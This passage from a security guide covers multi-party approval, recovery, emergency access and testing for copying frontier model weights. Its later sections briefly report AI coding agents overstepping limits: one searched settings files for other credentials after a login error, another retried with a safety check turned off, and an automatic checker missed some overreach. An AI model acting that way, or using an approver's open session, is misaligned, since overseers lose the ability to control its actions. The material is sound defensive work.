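For rare exports, several people should have to take part in using the key, because the delay is tolerable and one mistake can leak the whole model. Threshold decryption gives a stronger guarantee than a hardware module, but a module is easier to buy and maintain, so most developers would probably do better to start with one.

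Daily serving needs a broker that releases file keys, under standing approvals, to programs on confidential hardware.

The two can work together on a single copy. Suppose the engineer wants to send checkpoint 412 to cluster B, and the lab has divided the key that protects its file keys among the approvers' devices:

1. Storage staff copy the encrypted files to cluster B. This exposes nothing yet, because cluster B has no file key.
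2. Each approver's device shows the request. If the approver agrees, the device calculates a partial result for checkpoint 412's file key and encrypts it for the broker in cluster B, using the public key whose fingerprint appears in the request.
3. The broker combines the partial results inside its enclave and obtains the file key.
4. From then on, the broker gives the file key only to serving programs that match a standing approval.

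An administrator who diverts the files to server X in the first step gets a terabyte of encrypted data. Server X cannot decrypt the partial results either, because the devices encrypted them for cluster B. The approvers' decision therefore holds even if the storage staff ignore it. The weights are still at risk in cluster B, where they are in plaintext while the model runs and where anyone who can change the broker or tamper with the servers could take them.

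## Enrolling and replacing approvers, and handling emergencies

Every way of enforcing approvals depends on who was chosen as an approver. A broker checks signatures against a list of public keys, and a key divided into shares works for whoever received them. If the rule requires three approvals, an administrator who can edit the list can add three accounts of their own and supply all three. Someone who can name approvers therefore has more power than a real approver, who can supply only one approval.

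An attacker can also use that power to remove approvers until the lab has to fall back on a recovery or emergency procedure, which may be easier to defeat.

### Enrolling an approver

A careful enrollment has five steps:

1. Choose people who report to different managers, so that no manager can put pressure on a whole quorum. Screen them, and repeat the screening. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for staff with access to weights, while Thiergart and colleagues would rescreen custodians every 13 months.
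2. Check the person's identity face to face. Two existing approvers should meet the candidate and compare an identity document with the personnel file. The fake voice in the Retool attack is a good reason not to do this by phone.
3. Register two hardware keys. The candidate creates both key pairs at the meeting, and the witnesses write down the fingerprints of the public keys. The candidate carries one key and puts the other in a sealed, numbered bag in a safe somewhere else.
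4. Record the list where the identity provider's administrators cannot edit it. The enforcement point should hold its own copy, with each approver's name, group and public keys, the quorum rule, a version number and an expiry date.
5. Have the existing quorum sign the new list.

The enforcement point can then check each list against the one before it:

accept list k + 1 only if enough approvers on list k have signed it

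The version number prevents an attacker from resubmitting an old, validly signed list that still includes somebody who has left. An enclave with no permanent storage, like Monzo's, may lose the latest version number when it restarts. The expiry date limits how long an old list would work there. But if the approvers forget to renew the list, they lock themselves out, as can happen with Google Cloud's 730-day deadline.

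AWS applies some of these rules in its approval service. An administrator invites the approvers, and the team becomes active only if all of them accept within 24 hours. Members then have 24 hours to vote on any later change to the team, and anyone newly invited has another 24 hours to accept. The old team keeps working in the meantime. If one new person declines or doesn't answer, the whole change fails.

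Since ordinary requests also lapse after 24 hours without enough approvals, an attacker gains nothing by waiting until the approvers are on holiday.

### The first list

No quorum can sign the first list of approvers, because no approvers have been enrolled yet. In AWS's service, one administrator chooses the first approvers and sets how many of them must approve a request. Those approvers are sent invitations, which give some protection, but accepting one shows only that someone using the right account clicked a link. An attacker who controls the identity provider could accept every invitation.

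A lab can reduce this risk by gathering all the first approvers in one room. Each registers their keys in front of the others. A computer with no network connection then assembles the list and displays its hash, which everyone writes down. Two engineers install the list in the enforcement point, and each approver compares the hash reported there with the one they wrote down. A witness from outside the security team records the meeting. The lab should then delete the account used for the setup.

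Anyone who administered the storage before the meeting may have kept a copy of the decryption key, so the lab should create a new key after the first list takes effect and re-encrypt the weights with it.

### How the internet's root key is guarded

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Digital signatures protect its answers from forgery, and they all depend on one key, the root key signing key. *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter and Lamb, 2010) sets out roles for the meetings, called ceremonies, at which people use this key. One person runs the ceremony, others control the safes, and internal and external witnesses watch.

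Under IANA's current *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the key sits in hardware security modules that work only when three of seven named custodians, the Crypto Officers, take part. The officers must come from separate organizations unconnected to the key's operator, ICANN (the non-profit that coordinates internet names) or Verisign (the company that submits other keys for signing). They must remain in the role for as long as the module is active.

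Every officer's smartcard uses the PIN 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the PIN adds no security. The protection comes from keeping everything needed to activate the modules inside secure facilities, while each officer holds the key to a safe deposit box there. An officer can't use a card at home, and facility staff can't open the boxes without breaking in or obtaining the officers' keys.

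IANA also plans for losses. Seven Recovery Key Share Holders have shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five can rebuild it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. The policy calls for one recovery procedure when two to four shares are lost and another when more than four are. It doesn't explain these boundaries, but the reason is probably that losing two shares leaves only the five needed to rebuild the key, while anyone who found five lost shares could rebuild it themselves. For the same reason, a lab should treat the loss of a full quorum of credentials as a possible theft, even if each loss looked like an accident.

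CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) reports that participants sometimes use a key signing ceremony to change custodians, and that external auditors and occasional guests attend. Outsiders can also check the scripts, audit logs and photographs through links in IANA's *DNSSEC Information*.

An AI lab could copy most of this for changes to its list of approvers, which might happen a few times a year. It would be too slow for weekly copies of weights, since IANA's operator is only required to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. IANA makes the operator's security staff responsible for the list of custodians, and its policy doesn't require the existing officers to approve a new one. A lab should be stricter about who names the custodians, because its security staff are among the people the approval rule is supposed to restrain.

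IANA publishes its custodians' names, but a lab would find this practice harder to copy because RAND advises treating details of the weight security system as sensitive from Level 4 upward. The lab could instead show its records to an outside auditor.

Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), the DNS operators can also move to a new key if the current one is stolen or nobody can reach it. A lab can change its keys too, but that doesn't protect weights that somebody has already copied.

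### Departures, lost keys and compromised approvers

**Departures.** When an employee leaves, the company usually disables their account at the identity provider, which closes most of their other access. But a key registered directly with the approval service keeps working, because approvals are independent of the main login. Before an approver's last day, the quorum should sign a new approver list that omits them, and the lab should collect both of their keys. The lab should also review the list when an approver changes jobs, because a reorganization can put three approvers under the same manager.

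AWS has the opposite problem, because a team can lose voters without anyone deciding that it should. An approver whose account is disabled can no longer vote but still counts as a member. AWS classes these approvers as inactive, along with any who have not responded to two or more requests, and emails administrators a monthly report on teams that include them. Since March, administrators have also been able to send practice requests, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026).

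**Lost keys.** An approver who loses one key can keep working with the other. But one key should not be enough to register a replacement, because a thief who finds a key could then add several more. The quorum should sign the change, just as it would for a new approver. Someone who has lost both keys should repeat the whole enrollment. RAND recommends making it "very easy and blameless" to report a lost device. This seems especially important here, because an approver who is too embarrassed to report a loss promptly gives whoever finds the key more time to use it.

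**Suspected compromise.** Speed matters most when an attacker may control an approver's key. With AWS's service, the team should remove that approver first and replace them later. A change that only removes someone takes effect once the team approves it, but one that also invites a new approver has to wait for that person to accept. A team of three can't do this, because AWS doesn't allow smaller teams. An attacker who has taken over the administrator's account may be able to delay the removal, since administrators can cancel a pending change.

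A lab that builds its own system could let any approver suspend another immediately, for perhaps three days, while the quorum decides what to do. A suspension must not reduce the number of approvals required, or an attacker with one key could suspend people until that key alone was enough. The lab should also cancel pending requests that the suspended approver has signed, review that person's recent approvals, and use the tracing table to find who shares a device or administrator with them.

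### When an approver leaves with a share of the key

If the approvers hold shares of a decryption key, deleting a name from a list does not cancel that person's share. In the earlier example, the secret was 42, any two of three people could recover it, and the first and third people held the shares 59 and 93. The lab can issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a line with a different slope, say 30:

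f(1) = 72, f(2) = 5, f(3) = 35 (modulo 97)

Suppose the first person has left with the old share, 59, and obtains the third person's new one, 35. The two points lie on different lines, so combining them gives the wrong answer:

slope = (35 − 59) / 2 = −12

secret = 59 + 12 = 71

New shares therefore make a single old share useless, provided the remaining approvers destroy their old shares. But two people who kept old shares can still combine 59 and 93 to get 42. Once a full quorum of old shares is outside the lab's control, the lab must create a new secret, encrypt the file keys again under it, and destroy the old encrypted copies. If an attacker may already have copied those, the lab must also encrypt the weights again with new file keys.

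### A 3-of-5 team that loses three members

Suppose a lab requires three of its five approvers to agree before anyone can copy its weights or change the list of approvers. The research lead resigns in March. In May, the serving engineer loses both keys in a house fire because the spare was also at home. In June, the lab finds malware on the training engineer's workstation and suspends that approver. Only the security engineer and the security manager are left, and they can neither approve a copy nor add new approvers, because each requires three approvals.

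The team was in difficulty well before June. If each approver is reachable 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier examples, the chance of reaching three falls with each loss:

| Approvers left | Chance that three are reachable |
|---|---|
| 5 | 94% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 2 | 0% |

Prompt replacement would probably have prevented the problem. Suppose each approver has a 20 percent chance of dropping out over a year. If the lab replaces nobody, the chance of losing at least three of the five that year is:

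10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8 percent

If the lab brings the team back to five every month, an approver's chance of dropping out between replacements is about 1.8 percent. The chance that three drop out in the same month at some point in the year is then about 0.07 percent. This assumes that people drop out independently. But colleagues sometimes leave together to start a company, and a flaw in one model of security key could lock out several approvers in a day, so the lab still needs a way to recover when it loses several approvers at once.

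### Four ways to recover

The simplest precaution is to enroll spare approvers, though this reduces security somewhat. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each approver, the chance of compromising at least three rises from 0.12 percent with five approvers to 0.38 percent with seven.

The lab could instead enroll three reserves who can vote only on changes to the list, and let any four of the eight people change it. In the example, the two remaining approvers and two of the reserves could appoint replacements. The chance of an attacker compromising four of the eight is about 0.04 percent, so this adds little risk, as long as the reserves don't all depend on the same login system or administrator.

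**Sealed credentials.** The lab can put several recovery keys in numbered, tamper-evident bags and give them to people in different departments or outside the company. Any three keys might be enough to sign a new list of approvers. A key doesn't identify the person who uses it, so the holders should open the bags together, in front of a witness. They should also have to show the sealed bags once a year, much as the people who hold shares of IANA's recovery key prove that they still have them.

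**A delay with alerts.** The two remaining approvers could propose a new list that takes effect after seven days unless someone objects. The system would alert everyone on the old list through channels that don't depend on the main identity provider. An attacker with two stolen keys would then succeed only if nobody noticed and objected within the week. One objection should pause the countdown and require a meeting in person, but not cancel the recovery, because then a single compromised approver could block it forever. No single administrator should be able to control the clock that times the delay.

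At Level 5, RAND requires an "irrecoverable key policy" for every key that encrypts the weights or gives access to them. The company must have no other way in and no process for requesting one, so if it loses a key, it loses the data that key protected. RAND presumably requires this because an attacker could also use any other way in.

| Way to recover | Who could misuse it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
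| Reserves who can repair the list | Any four of the eight people | More people to enroll and screen |
| Sealed credentials | Holders of enough bags | Yearly inspections |
| Delay with alerts | Two approvers, if nobody sees the alerts | A week without new approvals |
| No recovery | Nobody | Permanent loss of whatever only the quorum could open |

The harm from having no recovery method depends on what the quorum controls. In the example, the servers can keep loading the model under their standing approvals, so the lab has lost only the ability to copy its weights. If every remaining copy needs a divided key, the lab could lose a model that cost many millions of dollars to train.

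A lab may also have a recovery method it doesn't know about. If the engineers who run the approval service can install a new list of approvers after the quorum is lost, they can also do so while the quorum is still intact. AWS's support staff have a comparable power, because they can restore a team that has lost its quorum or whose members cannot log in because someone deleted the Identity Center instance.

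For most labs, the best combination seems to be reserve approvers and a delay. A lab that aims for Level 5 can still enroll reserve approvers, since they would use the normal process, but it would have to give up any procedure that works without the quorum.

### Emergency access

Unlike recovery, which creates a new quorum, emergency access lets people act without the usual quorum. Barrett and colleagues call this "breakglass", after fire alarms that are set off by breaking glass, and define it as a mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely. It is useful when something fails in a way nobody foresaw.

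An attacker will use whichever route is easier. The split quorum in the earlier calculation gave an attacker a 0.31 percent chance of success. Suppose the lab also gives its on-call engineer an emergency account that can read the weights, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking it over. The total becomes:

0.0031 + 0.9969 × 0.05 = 5.3 percent

One account has made the system about 17 times easier to defeat. A safer version would need several restrictions:

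- It has its own quorum, for example one on-call engineer and one on-call security officer. They use directly registered keys, because the emergency may be a failure of the identity provider.
- It permits repairs on machines that already hold the weights, but no new destinations and no changes to the list of approvers.
- It ends after an hour, and the hardware limit on outgoing data stays in force, since a time limit alone would not prevent a copy.
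- Every approver gets an alert when the access begins, and any one of them can end it.

Afterward, somebody has to check what the engineers did. At Google, teams typically review their own emergency access, perhaps by going through the past week's cases at a regular meeting. Barrett and colleagues argue that close colleagues can spot even well-disguised misuse, such as a coworker repeatedly opening something they don't need. A central team looks for outside attackers, who may do only one or two odd things in each part of the company. Google also has staff attach a reference, such as a bug or ticket number, so software can check whether the access matched the stated problem.

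Reviewing emergency access afterwards cannot bring back stolen weights, so a lab should rely on reviews mainly to keep such access rare. For weights, once a month would probably be too often. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a strong habit of auditing, emergency access can become "an everyday occurrence". They also treat its repeated use for the same task as a sign that engineers need a safer ordinary command for that task.

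### Actions that cannot wait

NIST warns about waiting for a second person in a safety emergency, and AWS similarly tells customers that its service may not suit operations that have to run without delay. RAND is stricter at Level 5, where a company must never breach its security policies, even if the system is down. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even when they could diagnose a production failure by doing so.

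These positions conflict less than they seem to, because most urgent safety measures don't require anyone to release weights. If a model is helping an attacker or behaving dangerously, any one staff member should be able to stop it, cut its network connection or withdraw its decryption key immediately. The worst result of a mistaken or malicious shutdown is an outage, though that could be serious if hospitals or emergency services depend on the model. The standing approvals already cover restarting it on approved machines.

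Although one person should be able to stop a model, deleting its weights should require a quorum, because a lab with no other copy can't reverse the deletion. The attack on Stryker showed how much damage someone can do by issuing a destructive command from one administrator's account.

The hardest case is an emergency in which the lab must move weights quickly, such as a fire or flood at the only data center that holds them. The DNS operators have dealt with a similar problem by preparing in advance. IANA's policy normally forbids root signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IANA updated the policy to let the operators prepare extra signatures and store them securely when they might be unable to hold later ceremonies. The key's operator and Verisign must both agree, and their executives must approve.

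A lab could prepare for a disaster in the same way. The full quorum would approve sending one encrypted copy to a named standby cluster, and renew that approval every three months. The attack on Drift showed the danger of long-lasting approvals, but there the attacker had tricked the signers into approving a takeover. The lab's approval would fix the destination, so someone who stole it could only send an encrypted copy to the lab's own machines. The file key would need a separate approval, which the quorum could give once the copy had arrived.

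## Testing whether the approvals mean anything

A lab can enroll its approvers carefully and plan for emergencies, and still not know whether an approval reflects the approver's considered decision. An attacker may be able to approve requests in an approver's name, or the approvers may approve requests without thinking. These failures need separate tests because a strong login system doesn't stop an approver from approving everything, and even careful approvers can't review requests that an attacker approves as them.

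### The identity-provider takeover test

The lab gives authorized testers full administrative control of the main identity provider to see whether they can fake approvals. It doesn't ask them to break in first, because that could take most of their time and would test the provider's defenses rather than the approvals.

The testers target a decoy checkpoint, a file of random numbers that the lab stores, encrypts and protects exactly like real weights. Barrett and colleagues recommend a separate test environment with its own credentials, so that mistakes can't harm the live system. That environment is good for rehearsal, but it may lack the forgotten account or old exemption that makes the real system weak. The final test should therefore use the live system, and a few people outside the identity team should be able to stop the test.

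The testers must not deceive the real approvers, whose judgment needs a separate test. Before starting, the lab writes down how many approvals it expects the testers to get, which is one in the three-approval design. If they get two, the lab missed a shared dependency when it traced what each approval depends on.

| What the testers try | Result that counts as a pass | Alert it should raise |
|---|---|---|
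| Reset an approver's login, register a new security key and vote | They get no more approvals than the lab predicted | New key on an approver's account, sent to that approver and the security team |
| Create an account, add it to the approver group and vote | The vote doesn't count, because the account is not on the signed list | Approver group changed; vote from an unlisted account |
| Redirect an approver's notifications and codes to themselves | They gain no extra approval, and the real approver still hears about the request | Contact details changed, sent to the old address and by a second channel |
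| Lower the quorum, or exempt copying from approval | The old rule applies until the old quorum agrees to change it | Policy change requested, sent to every approver |
| Reach the decoy through a backup, a storage account, the emergency account or an altered loading program | No readable part of the decoy leaves the approved machines | Unexpected account or program reading a checkpoint, sent to the on-call security officer |

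What to test depends on the product. AWS's customers should try redirecting both the emailed requests and the emailed voting codes. AWS asks for a code only when somebody votes, so testers who log in as an approver but can't get the code may still be able to read which checkpoint is about to move and where. They should also check whether the service limits how many new codes they can request. An approver who receives a code without voting should report it at once, since somebody else may be logged in as them.

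Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) describes a product that requires a second person to approve changing the approval configuration or disabling multifactor authentication. This protection applies while an approval policy is attached to the customer's account, so testers should also try to detach the policy.

Testers can try logging in to the emergency account from an ordinary desk. Barrett and colleagues recommend that one kind of emergency access work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security.

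Testers should also record what they can learn from each refusal. Barrett and colleagues warn that detailed error messages can help someone work out the policy. For instance, an attacker who sees "one more approval needed from the security group" learns whom to target next.

The lab should name a person to receive each alert and set a deadline, perhaps 15 minutes, for that person to recognize the attack and respond. Otherwise the alerts may achieve nothing. CISA (2023) tested an organization with mature security that never detected the testers, even when they tried to provoke a response. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a two-phase method that a lab could copy, in which testers first try to stay hidden and then try to set off a response. For example, a lab's testers could quietly add one approver, then add ten in a minute.

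The lab should count a blocked attempt as a failure if nobody notices it, because an unnoticed attacker can keep trying. Alerts also need a channel that the main identity provider doesn't control, or the testers could delete them.

Barrett and colleagues advise running access tests before changes to code or permissions take effect. The attempts to add an approver and lower the quorum are easy to automate for this purpose. The full exercise could run once a year, and in some years the testers could start with control of the fleet tool or the approval service instead.

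### What hospitals have learned about second checks

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a child receives it. To measure how well this works, Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observed doses with the patients' records to find errors.

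The hospital's policy required independent checks for 3,563 of the doses, in which the second nurse works out the answer without hearing it from the first. Nurses made an independent check on 36 of these doses, or 1 percent. On 92.5 percent they made a primed check, in which the first nurse gives the second some of the answer, such as the name of the drug. The rest had an incomplete check or none.

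The primed checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. Westbrook and colleagues counted 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses without a full double check. Only 231 doses were in the second group, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to judge whether those work.

Nurses also double-checked some doses when the policy didn't require it, and those doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37. Perhaps a check is better when a nurse asks for it because something seems doubtful. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so other differences between the doses could explain the result.

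A manager who checked only whether a second nurse took part would have seen excellent compliance. Approval logs for model weights have the same weakness, because they record that a second person agreed but not whether that person assessed the request themselves. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* and warn that a documented check is not necessarily independent. Time pressure and a belief that the risk is low make nurses less likely to follow the rules.

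Familiarity can also weaken a check. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study that observed children's wards, calls the primed checks there "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver who is asked every week to approve copying the same weights to the same cluster could easily think the same way.

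Researchers have only recently tested properly independent checks against single checks. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses worked through simulated medication rounds with planted errors, checking alone in some and in pairs in others, in random order. Nurses working alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7 percent. If the second nurse had caught the same share of whatever the first one missed, the pairs would have done better:

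1 − (0.337 × 0.337) = 88.6 percent

Some errors are harder to see than others, so even two people who never speak will tend to miss the same ones. The trial also found evidence that people try less hard when somebody else is checking. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they checked first in a pair. Pairing gave them no significant benefit, while experienced nurses went from catching 63.2 percent of errors alone to 82.5 percent in pairs.

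### How far the hospital evidence carries over

Hospital error rates do not transfer directly to approvals of access to model weights. A nurse is looking for accidental errors, while an attacker can design a request to look routine, which makes the approver's job harder. But nurses check many doses during a busy shift, while a lab's approvers may see only a few important requests a week and can spend ten minutes on each. Approvers, like nurses, probably check less well when someone has given them the answer or when they expect someone else to catch the mistake.

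Software reviewers show a similar pattern. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 volunteers, mostly software engineers, to review a code change with two planted security flaws. Without special instructions, 3 percent found an error message that exposed sensitive data, and 21 percent found an outdated method of protecting passwords. Among those told to look for security problems, 46 percent found the first flaw and 61 percent found the second. Adding a checklist, even one written for that code change, did not help further. One reviewer who missed a flaw had assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment".

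Repetition seems to make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, a coding agent that asks permission before running commands. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

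These results probably understate how well people guarding frontier weights would do, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic checker to replace these prompts. But the decline over a session is a good reason to keep requests rare. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger, but the higher rate at least suggests that they read the plans.

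A lab can use these findings to make its approvals more independent. It could hide earlier approvals until everyone has voted, so that the security officer doesn't see that an engineer has already agreed. It could ask each approver to look up the expected destination in the project's plan and enter it before seeing the request. The approver's device would then show the actual destination for comparison. The lab could also give each approver a specific question, such as whether this team needs a full copy. Nobody seems to have tested these ideas on access to weights, so a lab should measure whether they help.

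### Saying no to a senior colleague

Zhao and colleagues write that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's work. Engineers may similarly hesitate to refuse a manager's request. To ease that pressure, Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security or investigations team afterward, or having someone independent audit all or some approvals of a certain type.

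Sampled audits are better at catching a habit than a single theft. If auditors pick 10 percent of approvals at random, one improper approval has a 10 percent chance of selection. The chance that they pick at least one of twenty is 88 percent:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent

A lab should also let approvers refer requests for full copies of the weights to the security team before any weights are transferred. For example, a "hold" button could pause the request and alert the team without telling the requester who pressed it.

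Written rules make refusing less personal. *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability* (Adkins, Valchev and colleagues) advises companies to document when approvers should grant access and when they might refuse. It recommends letting reviewers decline requests they don't understand and exempting no one from review because of seniority. It also suggests having an experienced reviewer look over a new reviewer's decisions. A lab could train approvers this way, provided the trainee's vote doesn't count yet.

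### Practice approvals and planted requests

It is easier to find approvers who don't respond than those who approve requests without thinking. In March 2026, AWS introduced practice approvals to identify unresponsive approvers. AWS's *Baseline an approval team* explains that an administrator selects some or all of a team, and AWS sends them a test request to answer in the approval portal. The administrator can then see when each approver was last active. Teams become unreliable because members leave, lose interest or were the wrong choice from the start. AWS recommends a practice request every 90 days, and its *Team health for Multi-party approval* warns that a team can become unhealthy if an approver goes that long without responding.

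A practice approval shows only that somebody can log in to the account and respond. That person may not have read the request, and could be an attacker who has taken over the account. If approvers get used to accepting test requests, the exercise may train them to approve without reading.

A lab can test approvers' judgment by planting requests that they ought to refuse. One might ask to copy the decoy checkpoint to a server that isn't on the list of permitted destinations. Another might look normal except that the requester, who knows about the test, denies having sent it when an approver calls. Approvers should know that the lab does this, but not when. Before sending a planted request, the lab can mark its one-time number as used, so that the enforcement point will reject the request even if everyone approves it.

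### Four measures and how they mislead

No single measure can tell a lab whether its approvers are careful.

| Measure | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Approvers who never say no | Few refusals may mean good requests; many may mean a confusing form |
| Time from opening a request to deciding | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the request | Experts are fast, and a slow approver may have gone to lunch |
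| Planted bad requests caught | Whether approvers spot known kinds of attack | Obvious plants make the team look good, and small numbers prove little |
| Use of emergency access | Normal approvals that are too slow or too hard to get | No recorded use may mean that people have found an unrecorded way around |

AWS's monthly report counts requests, responses, expiries and cancellations but doesn't list refusals separately, so a customer would have to calculate the refusal rate from its own logs.

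The time someone spends on a review is only a rough guide to how careful they were. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the leaky error message, but the link was not significant for the outdated password protection. Looking longer may not help someone who doesn't know what is wrong with that protection.

Planted requests come closest to measuring how well approvers catch bad requests, but a lab needs many of them to get a reliable result. A team that catches only half of all bad requests still has a 6 percent chance of catching four out of four. With one planted request a month, a team that catches 80 percent has a 7 percent chance of catching all twelve in a year.

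The lab should also record whether the whole quorum stopped each planted request, because careful individuals can still make a weak team. Suppose each of five approvers independently catches 70 percent of bad requests, and any two approvals are enough. If a refusal doesn't stop the request, it succeeds whenever at least two of the five are fooled:

1 − 0.7⁵ − (5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴) = 47 percent

Nearly half of the bad requests would get through. If one refusal paused the request for the security team to investigate, an attacker would have to fool everyone who responded before the second approval arrived. If only two people responded, the attacker would have a 9 percent chance of succeeding. Under this rule, a single compromised approver could delay legitimate copies, but that seems worth accepting for full copies of the weights.

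The lab should count exemptions and standing approvals as well as emergency access, since all three are ways around an approval rule. In Claude Code, where users can turn the permission prompts off, Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate for the remaining prompts doesn't cover those sessions. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular drills of the emergency procedure. The lab should record these drills separately so that they aren't mistaken for real use.

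### When software clicks "approve"

A vote can come from an approver's account, laptop and browser without the approver having decided anything. Software agents can now operate a person's programs, including a browser that is already logged in. If an approver tells an agent to "clear my pending reviews", it might open the approval page and accept every request. This requires no stolen password, and the approval service would record the votes as ordinary ones.

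Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who already delegates reviews of other people's code changes to Claude Code. He lets it work on his own code without asking permission, but he goes back to checking each of those reviews himself.

Agents also sometimes go beyond what their users intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. One agent hit a login error and searched settings files for other credentials. Another failed a safety check and tried again with the check turned off. An agent that treats a missing approval as an obstacle to get around might use an approver's open session if it can reach one.

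Having a second model check an agent's actions helps, but that model can misjudge whether the user approved them. Anthropic's automatic checker missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for the action. Anthropic says the checker is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

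Even so, software may be good at refusing requests. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the checker blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and the people caught only 6 that it had allowed. A lab could therefore let a program veto requests but not supply any of the required approvals. If agents voted on behalf of several approvers, their votes might not be independent, because the agents could all run on the same model and be misled by the same text.

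To keep AI agents from voting, a lab can require a physical touch on a security key for every approval instead of an emailed code, which an agent could read. A touch proves that something pressed the key at that moment, which software on the laptop can't do by itself, but not who pressed it or whether they read the request. A fingerprint reader on the key would help identify the person, but an agent, like malware, could still get a request approved with a touch that its user meant for an ordinary login.

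A separate signing device that displays the request makes that mistake less likely. The agent must not be able to operate the device, so the lab should block features that let a user view and control a phone from a laptop.

The lab can test the approvals by giving an agent a volunteer approver's logged-in session and mailbox and telling it to clear all pending requests, including one for a decoy checkpoint. The test passes if the agent cannot complete an approval and the volunteer's signing device displays the decoy request before prompting for a touch.
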